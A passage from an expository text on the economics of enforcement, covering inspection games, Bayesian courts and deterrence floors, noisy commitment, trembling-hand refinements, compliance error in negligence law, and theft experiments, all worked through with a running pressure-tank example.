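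Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, add another motive for inspecting, which is to learn. Opportunities to break the rule come and go, as when someone discovers an accounting loophole and the authorities later close it. The enforcer cannot see whether such an opportunity exists and finds out only by catching someone. If she uses her data to decide where an inspection is worthwhile today, she does no better in the long run than if she had no data, because she stops looking wherever things seem safe and never learns that they have changed. A far-sighted enforcer keeps some inspections going for the information. Firms that expect this extra monitoring violate less, so her wish to learn partly substitutes for a commitment to inspect.

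The enforcer benefits from her record of detections only if firms cannot see it. Firms that see it can tell when she is likely to be watching closely and adjust their violations accordingly. Che and colleagues find that her losses are then as large as they would be without any data.

They also consider an enforcer who can fully commit to an inspection rate. She can deter every violation by inspecting slightly more often than the rate at which violating breaks even. In the running example, that means inspecting 36 per cent of firms and continuing to do so after violations have stopped. An enforcer who cannot commit inspects 35.7 per cent, which costs almost the same, but 14.3 per cent of firms still violate. If fewer did, inspecting would not be worthwhile for her. Tsebelis maintains that the paradox survives even when the police choose their inspection rate first, but in his argument they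 want to cut back once the public complies, and police who had really bound themselves could not do so. Firms also have to be able to see the commitment. The next section, on mistakes, covers Kyle Bagwell's result on what happens when they see it imperfectly.

### A court that knows most firms comply

Now suppose the enforcer brings every firm before a court, and the court makes the strategic choice of how to respond to an incriminating pressure test. The error rates are again α = 0.05 and β = 0.30, but here they describe the evidence, so the test looks incriminating for 5 per cent of sound tanks and 70 per cent of substandard ones.

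If nearly all firms comply, most failed tests come from sound tanks. Out of 1,000 firms with 10 violators, about 7 violators and 50 compliant firms fail the test. A court that knows this will see a roughly one in eight chance that a firm that failed is guilty, and will acquit. Since it will acquit every firm with the same evidence, no firm has a reason to comply.

*Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2006) shows that if jurors are Bayesian and have imperfect information, some crime remains even when there is no limit on the punishment. Bayesian jurors combine the evidence with how common the crime is, in the way probability theory prescribes.

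A simple version of the floor follows from Bayes' rule. Let v again be the share of firms that violate, and let the court find against a firm only when the evidence is incriminating and the probability of guilt is at least t, the standard of proof. After a bad test, the odds that the firm violated are

[v / (1 − v)] × [(1 − β) / α].

The court will convict only if these odds are at least t / (1 − t). The lowest violation rate at which it is willing to do so therefore satisfies

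v / (1 − v) = [t / (1 − t)] × [α / (1 − β)].

In the example, α / (1 − β) is 0.05/0.70, or about 0.071. At a standard of 0.5, the odds of violation are also 0.071, so the floor is 6.7 per cent. At a standard of 0.9, the odds are nine times as high, and 39 per cent of firms violate.

The violation rate settles at the floor because at any lower rate the court would acquit everyone, and violations would rise. At a higher rate the court would convict on every bad test, and a sanction of 40 would then make all firms comply. At the floor the court has no preference between convicting and acquitting on a bad test, and it convicts just often enough to make complying and violating equally attractive to a firm. With a sanction of 40, the share of bad tests that lead to conviction is 10/(0.65 × 40), or 38 per cent. Real judges don't decide at random, but a mixture of strict and lenient judges would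 have the same effect. Doubling the sanction halves this share and leaves the violation rate unchanged, just as it halved inspections in the inspection game.

Allowing courts to convict only on incriminating evidence rules out an outcome in which every firm violates and is convicted whatever its test shows. If courts could ignore a clean test, they could reasonably convict every firm when all were violating, and a firm would then gain nothing by complying.

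Friedman and Wickelgren find that better evidence and a stricter evidence requirement for starting a prosecution both lower the floor. The table below shows how much this could matter in the example. In the last column, the court can act only if a tank fails two tests with independent errors, which reduces α to 0.0025 and raises β to 0.51.

| Standard of proof | Violation rate at the floor, one test | Violation rate at the floor, two failed tests |
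|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 39.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.95 | 57.6% | 8.8% |

Requiring two failed tests lets half of all violators through, and the smallest sanction that deters rises from 15.4 to 20.5. The requirement still cuts violations by about nine-tenths at the 0.9 standard, because the court can believe the evidence when both tests fail. The improvement would be smaller if the two tests tended to go wrong together, for example because they shared a faulty gauge.

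When error rates were fixed, cutting the false-alarm rate α by one point improved deterrence as much as cutting the missed-violation rate β by one point. The floor on the violation rate depends on the ratio of α to 1 − β, so false alarms matter far more. With one test and a standard of proof of 0.9, reducing missed violations from 30 to 20 per cent lowers the floor only from 39 to 36 per cent. Reducing false alarms from 5 to 2 per cent, with missed violations still at 30 per cent, lowers it to about 20 per cent.

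This assumes that the court knows how common violations are and weighs the enforcer's evidence against that rate, which some adjudicators probably don't do. A judge who thinks inspectors seldom bring a case without good reason may start from a probability of guilt much higher than the industry's true violation rate, and convict when she should acquit under the model. Firms would then comply more, partly because of her mistaken belief.

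### What a court could do if it bound itself in advance

A statute could take the decision away from the court by making a failed pressure test a violation in itself. Violating would then raise a firm's expected sanctions by 26 for a gain of only 10, so every firm would comply. The court would still penalise 5 per cent of firms each year, all of them innocent. The results for fixed error rates assume a court willing to keep penalising firms in this situation.

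In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) derive the best policy for a criminal court with this kind of commitment when the defendant knows whether he is guilty and the court does not. The court first offers a plea bargain. If the defendant rejects it, he goes to trial, which ends either in acquittal with no punishment or in conviction with the highest sentence the law allows. Guilty defendants find this all-or-nothing trial the least attractive kind, so they take the plea and only innocent defendants go to trial.

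In the tank example, a violator expects to pay 28 at trial and a compliant firm expects to pay 2. If the enforcer offers to settle for 27, violators accept and compliant firms refuse, so only innocent firms go to trial. A court free to infer this would acquit them all, and then no violator would settle. The scheme works only if the court punishes some defendants even though it could have inferred that they were innocent.

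Siegel and Strulovici see hints of such commitment in existing practice, such as not telling jurors what sentence a conviction will bring. They also find that the evidence needed for conviction should be able to vary by crime, which "beyond a reasonable doubt" does not allow. But they assume that changing the sentences does not affect the quality of the evidence as long as defendants still report their guilt truthfully, an assumption they call strong. Firms facing a much larger fine might hide more evidence or hire better experts, and witnesses might hesitate to testify.

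Commitment is also much less useful to a court that must limit the share of its findings that are wrong. If that share can be at most 1 − t, violators must make up at least t of the firms that the court penalises on a bad test. The same condition produced the floor, so a committed court with this limit can't get below it either. The value of commitment therefore depends on whether people will tolerate a court whose findings are mostly wrong because almost nobody breaks the rule. Many would not, even if they understood that the alternative was more violations.

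### When the evidence is an accusation

Unlike a pressure test, a witness cares what the court will do with the evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) studies a potential offender, such as a manager, who has two opportunities to break the law, each in view of a different employee. Either employee can accuse him. An accuser risks retaliation, which is worse if the manager is acquitted, and some employees have private reasons to want him convicted or acquitted regardless of what he did.

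The model compares two ways of handling several accusations. Suppose a manager faces two charges, and the judge thinks there is an independent 80 per cent chance that he is guilty of each. She requires 90 per cent to convict. If she considers the charges separately, she acquits on both. If she asks whether he committed at least one of the offences, the probability is 96 per cent and she convicts. Considering the charges together seems to make better use of the evidence.

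Combining charges can make the evidence nearly worthless once people anticipate it. When the punishment is severe, conviction on the combined charges must require both accusations. If one were enough, the manager would never offend, and a Bayesian judge would then have no reason to convict anyone. Knowing that both are required, the manager commits at most one offence. An employee who sees that offence expects that her colleague saw nothing and will probably stay silent. She hesitates to accuse the manager because a lone accusation would expose her to retaliation. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that her colleague has something to report, so she becomes more willing to make an accusation herself. Accusations therefore provide very little evidence of guilt. The ratio α / (1 − β) in the floor approaches 1, and the offence rate approaches the standard of proof.

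Judging each charge separately means employees don't have to guess what their colleagues will do. Harsher punishment then makes accusations more reliable, so offences almost disappear as the punishment grows, whereas severe penalties failed with the pressure test. When an organisation has to add charges together, Pei and Strulovici find that a milder punishment can deter better, since a single accusation may then be enough to convict.

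The case for separate charges is weaker in Pei and Strulovici (2021), a revised version of the paper in which employees differ in how much they lose by accusing the manager. Separate charges minimise the expected number of offences if employees seldom have a motive to accuse falsely and the court can tolerate a fairly large share of wrongful convictions. Otherwise combined charges do better, because they stop the manager from offending twice. Pei and Strulovici also consider a designer who commits in advance to a conviction probability for each set of accusations, subject to a limit on the share of wrongful convictions. When the punishment is large relative to the gain, this designer does little better than a judge who follows the better of the two rules.

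The same evidence can be strong or weak depending on what the adjudicator plans to do with it, which matters to a safety regulator who relies on whistleblowers. If two engineers each know of a separate shortcut, a rule that effectively requires both to come forward could keep both from reporting.

### A long silence

In the models so far, firms know what the enforcer can do. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026, first posted in 2025) drops that assumption. A firm deals with the same inspector year after year without knowing whether that inspector is constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate. A functioning one can choose between low and high effort, but some planned audits never happen at either level. The inspector doesn't know whether the firm always complies or would violate if that were profitable.

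Even a functioning inspector on low effort audits more often than a constrained one, so each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. After enough of these periods, the firm expects so few audits that it violates, even if it assumes that a functioning inspector would try as hard as possible. A functioning inspector does try that hard at this point, because violations are now common and well worth finding. This is the *capacity trap*. A more eager enforcer would reduce violations in the inspection game, but not here, because she is already trying as hard as she can and the firm doubts only her ability.

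In Lukyanov's example, a constrained inspector audits 2 per cent of the time, a functioning one audits 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and the firm initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If the players value the next period half as much as the current one, 61 missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee the trap, compared with 9,892 if they value it 99 per cent as much. If these figures were forecasts, the trap would have little practical importance, since no firm will go through 9,892 audit dates.

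They are worst-case guarantees, though, and firms could learn much faster. If the firm expects a functioning inspector to make a high effort from the start, one missed audit raises its odds that the inspector is constrained from even to almost five to one. The audit rate it expects next then falls from 41 per cent to 15. In the example, a firm that values the next period half as much as this one is sure to violate when it expects an audit rate below about 19 per cent, so one missed audit could be enough. The proof shows that the trap can happen, but not how often it does.

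An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect. The firm learns that the inspector can still carry out audits, and the inspector becomes more confident that the firm is honest. A finite run of clean audits always moves both sides' beliefs out of the range where the trap is certain, though another long silence may bring them back if the inspector has not become too confident in the firm. The firm therefore has to know about audits that found nothing. If a regulator published only its penalties, other firms could not tell whether a firm without penalties had passed its audits or had not been audited.

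Lukyanov also compares enforcement systems that start with the same average audit rate. In the example, raising the constrained rate from 2 to 12 per cent and lowering the maximum from 80 to 70 per cent keeps the average at 41 per cent. After one missed audit under high effort, the firm would now expect a rate of 27 per cent instead of 15. A regulator might achieve something like this by giving its weakest offices access to shared administrative support, at the expense of its best ones. The two systems might not cost the same, since improving a failing office may cost more than cutting back a good one saves.

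## What changes when the firm can break the rule by mistake

In the models so far, every firm that violates a rule chooses to. Real firms also break rules they meant to keep, as when a supplier delivers a cracked tank or a foreman forgets the annual pressure test. These lapses cause harm, and they also change deterrence. If no firm ever violated, an agency could make any threat because it would never have to carry it out, but when firms violate by mistake, it sometimes has to.

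### A threat that one mistake exposes

Suppose an agency has seen a violation and must decide whether to sue. A lawsuit costs it 12 and a win is worth 20, but the court misses violations with probability β. Before costs, the agency expects to gain 20(1 − β) from suing, which exceeds 12 only if β is below 0.4. It therefore sues at β = 0.3, where it expects 14, but not at β = 0.5, where it expects 10 and would lose 2 on average.

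With its usual numbers and β = 0.5, the firm gets 5 on average if it violates and is sued, compared with 15 if it complies. As in the earlier example of an empty threat, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the firm complies because the agency plans to sue, even though suing would lose the agency 2.

Reinhard Selten designed a test for such plans in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). The test alters the game so that every player takes every available action with at least some small probability, as if their hands sometimes slipped. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if Nash equilibria of the altered games approach it as these minimum probabilities shrink towards zero. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, gives an equivalent condition that is easier to apply. Under this condition, every player's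 strategy must stay a best response to some shared pattern of ever rarer mistakes.

If the firm breaks the rule by mistake one time in a thousand, then at β = 0.5 an agency that plans to sue loses 0.002 on average, while one that plans to do nothing loses nothing. Rarer mistakes shrink the loss but never remove it, so the plan to sue fails the test. A firm that understands this will break the rule and gain 10. At β = 0.3, the agency gains 2 whenever it has to sue, so the same plan passes.

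The fine doesn't enter the agency's calculation, so raising it from 40 to 400 wouldn't make the threat to sue credible. Missed violations lower the expected sanction gradually, but once they reach 40 per cent, the agency also has no reason to sue. One remedy is for the agency to pay part of its legal costs in advance. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes this point about nuisance suits, which are meritless claims that a plaintiff brings in the hope of a settlement. If the agency keeps lawyers on salary, so that it has already spent 5 of the 12, a lawsuit costs it only 7 more, and suing is worthwhile even at β = 0.5.

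Selten's simpler test from 1965, *subgame perfection*, rules out this particular threat. It requires that players be willing to follow their plans in every self-contained part of the game. Selten explains that it doesn't remove every difficulty and that he was premature in calling it "perfect". It can fail when a player doesn't know exactly what has happened. Suppose the firm can violate with either a thin tank or a second-hand one, and the agency can see only that the tank is substandard. The agency's decision then doesn't start a self-contained part of the game, because it depends on a choice the agency hasn't seen. Subgame perfection therefore doesn't apply to it, and the empty threat survives. If the firm can make mistakes, it will occasionally install each kind of substandard tank, and the agency would lose money by suing over either, so the threat is ruled out.

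Selten's test allows for mistakes by every player. In 2021, Farina and Sandholm introduced a one-sided version in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, for a poker program that plays without mistakes against people who make them. Its strategies are four or five times faster to compute than those under the closest two-sided test, but Farina and Sandholm warn against using it outside *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In other games, it can fail to rule out empty threats by the player who makes mistakes.

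Regulation isn't zero-sum, so it matters whose mistakes the test allows. If only the firm errs, the agency sometimes faces a violation, and an empty threat to sue fails the test. If only the agency errs, the firm never violates in the equilibrium with compliance, so an empty threat can pass because the agency never has to act on it.

### Commitments that others see imperfectly

The agency in that example knew the firm had broken the rule. An agency usually has only evidence, which can be wrong. Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

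Suppose an agency can commit to inspecting 36 per cent of firms, just enough to deter violations in the inspection game. Firms learn the rate from a published report that is occasionally wrong. If they are certain that the agency has chosen 36 per cent, they will treat a report of 10 per cent as a mistake and keep complying. The agency could then commit to 10 per cent and save money. Firms can work this out, so there is no equilibrium in which the agency chooses 36 per cent for certain.

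Reputation may not help. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) study a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors. The monopolist has a small chance of being able to commit in advance to a plan for fighting or tolerating each one, and the competitors observe its plan with a small chance of error. Since any plan can produce any signal, competitors who are already sure of the plan learn nothing from the signal. Every competitor therefore enters, and the monopolist never fights. An agency that committed to prosecuting every case would have the same trouble if firms heard about the policy only through unreliable word of mouth. However, Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude randomized plans and acknowledge that allowing them might restore other equilibria.

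A regulator can lose the benefit of committing to an inspection rate even when firms can observe the rate perfectly, if observing it costs them something. A firm that is already sure of the rate won't pay to check it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first mover's action has the same effect on payoffs as making the action invisible.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only equilibria in pure strategies, in which nobody chooses at random. Under fairly general conditions there is also a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the one with perfect observation as the noise disappears. In it the first mover usually makes the expected choice but sometimes doesn't, and that gives the second mover a reason to pay attention to the signal.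 Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend a result of this kind to games with many leaders and followers.

### Three equilibria in court

The court game has the same structure. The firm moves first, and the court sees a noisy signal of what the firm did. If pressure tests were always accurate, the court would convict violators and acquit everyone else, and all firms would comply. With the usual error rates and a standard of proof of 0.5, the violation rate settled at the 6.7 per cent floor, as long as the court could convict only on incriminating evidence. Without that restriction, the game has three equilibria.

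In the first, the one at the floor, the court acquits after every clean test and convicts after 38 per cent of failed tests, so firms are indifferent between complying and violating.

In the second, the court convicts after every failed test and after 62 per cent of clean ones. The gap between the two conviction rates is again 38 points, so firms still have no preference. The court will mix like this only if the probability of guilt after a clean test is exactly 50 per cent. Substandard tanks pass the test 30 per cent of the time and sound ones 95 per cent, so the violation rate v must satisfy 0.30v = 0.95(1 − v), which gives 76 per cent.

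In the third outcome, which the rule of evidence was meant to exclude, every firm violates and the court convicts regardless of the test result.

Only this last equilibrium is in pure strategies, so only it remains under Bagwell's restriction. The equilibrium at 6.7 per cent is the kind that van Damme and Hurkens defend. As tests become more accurate, it approaches full compliance, while the one at 76 per cent approaches universal violation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, find the same three equilibria in a game where both signals err equally often. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the first mover in that game departs from the commitment 10 per cent of the time in one mixed equilibrium and 90 per cent in the other.

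All three equilibria pass Selten's test, so we can't use it to choose among them. Failed tests and clean tests both occur in each equilibrium, so the court has to carry out its plan for each result at some point.

Van Damme and Hurkens built a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the mixed equilibrium close to full commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter call this unusual because it rejects a *strict* equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, for one in which players are indifferent. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, let populations of players adjust their behaviour over time. The pure equilibrium can emerge in most of their models, and in large finite populations it is the only long-run outcome when random experiments are very rare. The commitment outcome emerges only if players continuously switch to the best response to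 current play, which requires more information than real people have. Huck and Müller's student players nonetheless ended up close to the commitment outcome.

For a regulator, the rule of evidence settles most of this dispute. It bars convictions after clean tests, which both universal violation and the 76 per cent equilibrium require. That leaves only the 6.7 per cent equilibrium, so a rule that appears to protect defendants also prevents the two worst outcomes.

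### Lapses and the court's belief

The rule stays the same, but firms can now break it by mistake. The lapse rate, ε, is the probability that a firm that means to comply ends up with a substandard tank. The firm paid for a sound tank, so the lapse saves it nothing. The court can't tell a lapse from a deliberate violation and penalises both.

If no firm violates deliberately, the probability that a firm with a failed test has a substandard tank is

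ε(1 − β) / [ε(1 − β) + (1 − ε)α].

With a lapse rate of 2 per cent, the probability that a tank that fails the test is actually bad is 0.014/(0.014 + 0.049), or 22 per cent, so the court would acquit and firms would start violating on purpose. With a lapse rate of 10 per cent, the probability is 61 per cent, so the court convicts on every failed test. The dividing line is a lapse rate of 6.7 per cent, the same as the floor, because the court's decision depends only on how many tanks are bad, whether by mistake or on purpose.

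Below that line, enough firms violate deliberately to bring the total up to 6.7 per cent.

| Lapse rate, ε | Deliberate violations | Violations by mistake | All violations | Failed tests that lead to conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 38% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

While the lapse rate is below 6.7 per cent, each additional lapse replaces one deliberate violation, so the total violation rate stays at 6.7 per cent. Above that level, the court acts on the evidence, deliberate violation is no longer profitable, and the violation rate equals the lapse rate. A training programme that cut lapses from 5 to 2 per cent would therefore leave as many bad tanks as before, because courts would become slightly more doubtful about failed tests and some firms would exploit the doubt. If judges ignored how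 common violations are, they would convict anyway, and the training would reduce the number of bad tanks.

So very rare lapses don't restore deterrence. As ε shrinks towards zero with α still at 5 per cent, deliberate violations rise back to 6.7 per cent. But if α is zero, no sound tank ever fails, so a failed test proves a violation and the court convicts. Its threat to convict is therefore credible however rare lapses are, even at one in a million firms.

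The lapse rate needed to stop deliberate violations depends on the court's standard and on how many tests a tank must fail. If the court acts only when a tank fails two independent tests, a lapse rate of 1 per cent is enough at a standard of 0.5. With a single test and a standard of 0.9, the lapse rate would have to reach 39 per cent before the court trusted a failed test even if no firm violated the rule deliberately.

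Lapses also affect firms that mean to comply. With a lapse rate of 10 per cent, such a firm has a bad tank one time in ten, so it fails the test 11.5 per cent of the time instead of 5, and its expected sanction rises from 2 to 4.6. Much like a false finding, a lapse lowers the firm's benefit from trying to comply, so the smallest sanction that deters rises from 15.4 to 17.1. The largest sanction that a firm trying to comply can bear falls from 300 to about 130.

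### Which error is rarer

Even when lapses and false test failures are both rare, their relative frequency can determine whether a failed test probably indicates a violation. Suppose substandard tanks fail the test 70 per cent of the time. If lapses happen 1 per cent of the time and sound tanks fail 0.1 per cent of the time, a failed test makes a violation 88 per cent likely. If those two rates are swapped, a failed test makes a violation only 7 per cent likely.

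The result therefore depends on whether a theorist lets the test's false alarms or the firm's accidental lapses vanish first. Assuming that both are negligible isn't enough to predict what will happen. If false alarms vanish first, a failed test becomes proof of a violation while lapses still occur, so the court convicts every time and no firm violates on purpose. If lapses vanish first, they can't explain a failed test, so the court will convict only if some firms violate deliberately. The number of these firms shrinks as false alarms become rarer, but it reaches zero only when false alarms do.

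Adolph's *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games* (1996) adds mistakes in carrying out decisions to Bagwell's noisy signals. Oechssler and Schlag report that these mistakes restore the value of commitment. But according to Huck and Müller, she found that when noise is rare relative to these mistakes, the only pure equilibrium approaches that of the simultaneous-move game, in which commitment is worthless.

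Huck and Müller's description conflicts with Bayes' rule. When noise is much rarer than trembles, an unexpected signal almost certainly means that the first mover did something unexpected. The second mover should respond to it, and the first mover, knowing this, has good reason to keep the commitment. When noise is much more common than trembles, an unexpected signal is probably noise, so the second mover has little reason to respond. Oechssler and Schlag's account fits the condition that Huck and Müller give, so the name of the limiting game in the working paper is probably a mistake.

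The opposite mistake also matters in Adolph's setting, because a player who means to violate may comply by accident. In the court game without a rule of evidence, such firms could end the equilibrium in which everyone violates, because a clean test would then be evidence of innocence. When substandard tanks pass 30 per cent of the time, more than 24 per cent of firms would have to comply by accident or on principle before the court began to acquit after clean tests. If only 1 per cent of substandard tanks passed, about 1 per cent of firms would be enough.

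*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of imperfection. In a quantal-response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Commitment then regains its value even if observing it costs something. A firm that knows the agency sometimes sets the wrong inspection rate has a reason to check the rate.

### A test of logic and a fact about firms

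Selten's trembles differ from real lapses, such as a foreman forgetting a pressure test, though the symbol ε can stand for either. Trembles are a way to test whether a plan makes sense. They can push a player towards any action, and their probability shrinks to zero, so the test doesn't assume that they occur at any particular rate. Lapses have a rate that a regulator could in principle measure, and they mostly lead to violations, since few firms comply by accident. An equilibrium can therefore pass Selten's test and still be a bad guide to an industry where one firm in ten lapses.

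For example, an agency that commits to inspecting 36 per cent of firms has hardly any margin, because firms break even on violating at 35.7 per cent. A firm that tries to comply may still lapse and pay the sanction, which reduces what it gains by trying. At 36 per cent, a lapse rate of 0.8 per cent is enough to make deliberate violation worthwhile again. If the lapse rate is 5 per cent, the agency has to inspect 37.6 per cent of firms. The extra inspections cost little, but the agency has to know that it needs them. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (2018) finds more generally that a leader's best commitment can stop being the best once either side occasionally makes mistakes.

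Theorists also disagree about whether players should allow for their own mistakes. In a *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, a version of Selten's idea that Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, each player allows for others' future mistakes but not her own. Many theorists prefer it, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) still uses it as the benchmark for sound reasoning about later moves. In *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, Blume and Meier (2019) find it odd that a player may risk making a mistake later when she could secure the outcome she wants now.

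With a lapse rate of 10 per cent and a court that convicts on every failed test, a firm would save 2.6 a year in expected sanctions by eliminating its lapses. If a second inspection of each new tank would achieve this and cost less than 2.6 a year, the firm should pay for it. But managers may well see other firms' carelessness more clearly than their own, and an overconfident firm would skip the inspection and keep paying fines that it blamed on bad luck.

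The incentive to prevent lapses weakens if all firms act on it. Once the industry's lapse rate falls below 6.7 per cent, courts convict on only about 40 per cent of failed tests. A firm that eliminates a 5 per cent lapse rate then saves about 0.5, compared with 1.3 if courts convicted on every failed test.

### Compliance error in negligence law

American accident law has long dealt with lapses. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, calls an inadvertent failure to take a precaution that the law requires a *compliance error*. An example is forgetting to check the mirror, as opposed to deciding to drive without mirrors.

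Grady separates how good a precaution must be from how reliably people must take it. Courts set a reasonable standard for quality, using Judge Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. An airline, for example, needn't put bank-vault locks on its cargo doors. But once courts have decided that someone must inspect the doors before each take-off, they usually expect that no inspection will ever be missed.

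People can't avoid every error. Grady cites an estimate that a driver makes about one error every two miles, has a near collision every 500 miles and has a collision every 61,000. Eliminating these errors would take far more care than it is worth, just as a championship tennis player who never made an unforced error would have to play too cautiously to win. So even a sensible driver will sometimes be legally negligent, and drivers buy insurance because they know this.

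In one of Grady's cases, a roller-coaster employee had to brake each car as it came to a curve. Once, for no known reason, he didn't, and the car left the track. The court held that this lapse was negligence in itself. By contrast, a jury did not hold a lawyer liable after he admitted forgetting a filing deadline. Grady thinks the rule in the roller-coaster case is much more common, but his evidence, which he calls modest, comes mostly from appeal court decisions.

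In his account, courts are strict because they can't measure how careful someone is. A driver who looks out for pedestrians as often as anyone reasonably could will still miss one eventually, and that miss looks exactly like a careless driver's. To tell the two drivers apart, a court would need friends and colleagues to testify about the driver's character and habits, and it is cheaper to hold both drivers liable.

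The court game suggests another reason to be strict. Suppose the court wants to penalise only deliberate violations but can't distinguish them from lapses. A dishonest firm can then pass off its violation as a lapse, and lapses make innocent firms more likely to fail the test. With a lapse rate of 10 per cent and a standard of 0.5, the floor on deliberate violations rises from 6.7 to 14.1 per cent. Lapses bring the total share of firms with substandard tanks to 22.7 per cent. If the court penalised lapses too, only 10 per cent of firms would have substandard tanks, all because of lapses.

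Under a strict rule, a firm that was trying to comply still risks the full sanction for every lapse. A regulator with good evidence of intent, such as emails or a forged log, can reduce this problem by reserving the largest fines for deliberate violations. American courts do something similar when they award punitive damages for wilful negligence but not for a moment's inattention.

Grady's main subject is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident alone. He argues that the inference is strong when compliance errors are common relative to accidents that no reasonable care would have prevented. The court in the tank example makes a similar comparison between ε and α.

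He contrasts two disappearances in good weather. In one, a commercial aircraft vanished between Alaska and Seattle, and the court let the passengers' families rely on the doctrine. In the other, a crab boat sank after a witness had seen it "going along just like a duck", and the court found too little evidence of negligence. An airliner needs constant checks by pilots and mechanics, any of whom can forget one. It also has so much safety equipment that few crashes happen when everybody does their job. A crab boat needs fewer checks, and the sea can sink it without anyone's fault.

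Safety technology can make it easier to infer a lapse from an accident. Radar prevented many previously unavoidable crashes, but it also gave pilots a screen that they could forget to watch. Grady expects the inference to weaken again if later technology, such as a computer that watches the screen, removes more lapses than unavoidable accidents. He thinks most advances still strengthen the inference, and that a nuclear meltdown would be an exceptionally strong case for inferring negligence. The same comparison between lapses and unavoidable accidents would apply to accidents at AI companies.

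In the tank example, suppose better gauges cut false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent while lapses stay at 2 per cent. If no firm violates deliberately, a failed test now means a 59 per cent chance of a violation, up from 22 per cent. The court starts to convict on every failed test, deliberate violations stop, and the share of substandard tanks falls from 6.7 to 2 per cent. Lapses are as common as before, but more of them lead to conviction.

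## Laboratory experiments on errors and enforcement

Rizzolli and Stanca ran two experiments to test Png's result that false findings and missed violations do equal damage to deterrence.

### Stealing ten euros

In one experiment, 192 undergraduates in Milan could each steal €10 from a stranger. A student who stole kept the money but paid a €10 fine, unless a random error, with probability β, let them off. A student who didn't steal paid the same fine with probability α. The instructions stated both probabilities and used the word "steal".

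In the first study, 48 students made decisions under every combination of error rates. When they started with €10 and there were no errors, 29.2 per cent stole. The share rose to 81.3 per cent with β at 0.5, 86.5 per cent with α at 0.5, and 77.1 per cent with both at 0.25. Both kinds of error clearly increased theft, but the evidence that α increased it more than β was weak.

In the second study, 144 other students made one decision each. The gap was wider than in the first study, with 75.0 per cent stealing when β was 0.5 and 91.7 per cent when α was 0.5. False findings therefore seemed to be worse for deterrence, but this no longer appeared to be the case when Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money the students started with.

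| Error | Starting money | Final money if honest | Final money if a thief | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| α = 0.5 | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |
| α = 0.5 | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| β = 0.5 | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |

In the first two rows, stealing improves a student's chance of leaving with €20 instead of €10. In the last two, it improves the chance of leaving with €10 instead of nothing, and more students stole. Within each pair, the kind of error had almost no effect on how many students stole. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign that resentment of unjust fines or aversion to losses affected the decision to steal.

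If firms behave the same way, those that can easily afford the fine should respond about equally to α and β, and those that the fine might ruin should respond more to α. The students presumably had other money, so it is a little odd that €10 mattered so much to them. They seem to have treated the experiment as a separate account, as a manager might treat a fixed project budget.

A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the fine equalled the gain. With no errors, a thief paid back exactly what he had taken, so he broke even. With errors, stealing was always profitable on average. When α and β add up to 0.5, the deterrence condition requires a fine above €20, twice the actual fine. The results therefore show that more people steal when theft becomes profitable, but not whether the same errors would matter under a fine of €40, which should still deter theft. The regulator in the running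 example also has a fine that should deter despite errors.

Some students were honest for reasons other than money. Seven in ten didn't steal when stealing was free, and up to a quarter turned down a certain or possible profit. It's unclear how much of this reluctance would remain in a purchasing department. Nobody in the experiment found out who had paid a fine, and Rizzolli and Stanca acknowledge that public shame might make the two errors affect deterrence differently. Honest people can be sure of avoiding the shame of a conviction only if courts never convict the innocent. Firms that worry about their reputations might therefore be more sensitive to false findings than these students were.

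In a later theft experiment, Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) varied the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and compared fines with non-monetary sanctions. Non-monetary sanctions reduced stealing most when the procedure was severe, meaning that it leaned towards wrongful convictions. They argue that fines and lenient procedures deter less because they express less moral condemnation. If they are right, regulators who rely on fines are using the weaker sanction, though a company may not respond to condemnation as a student does.

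### People who judge on doubtful evidence

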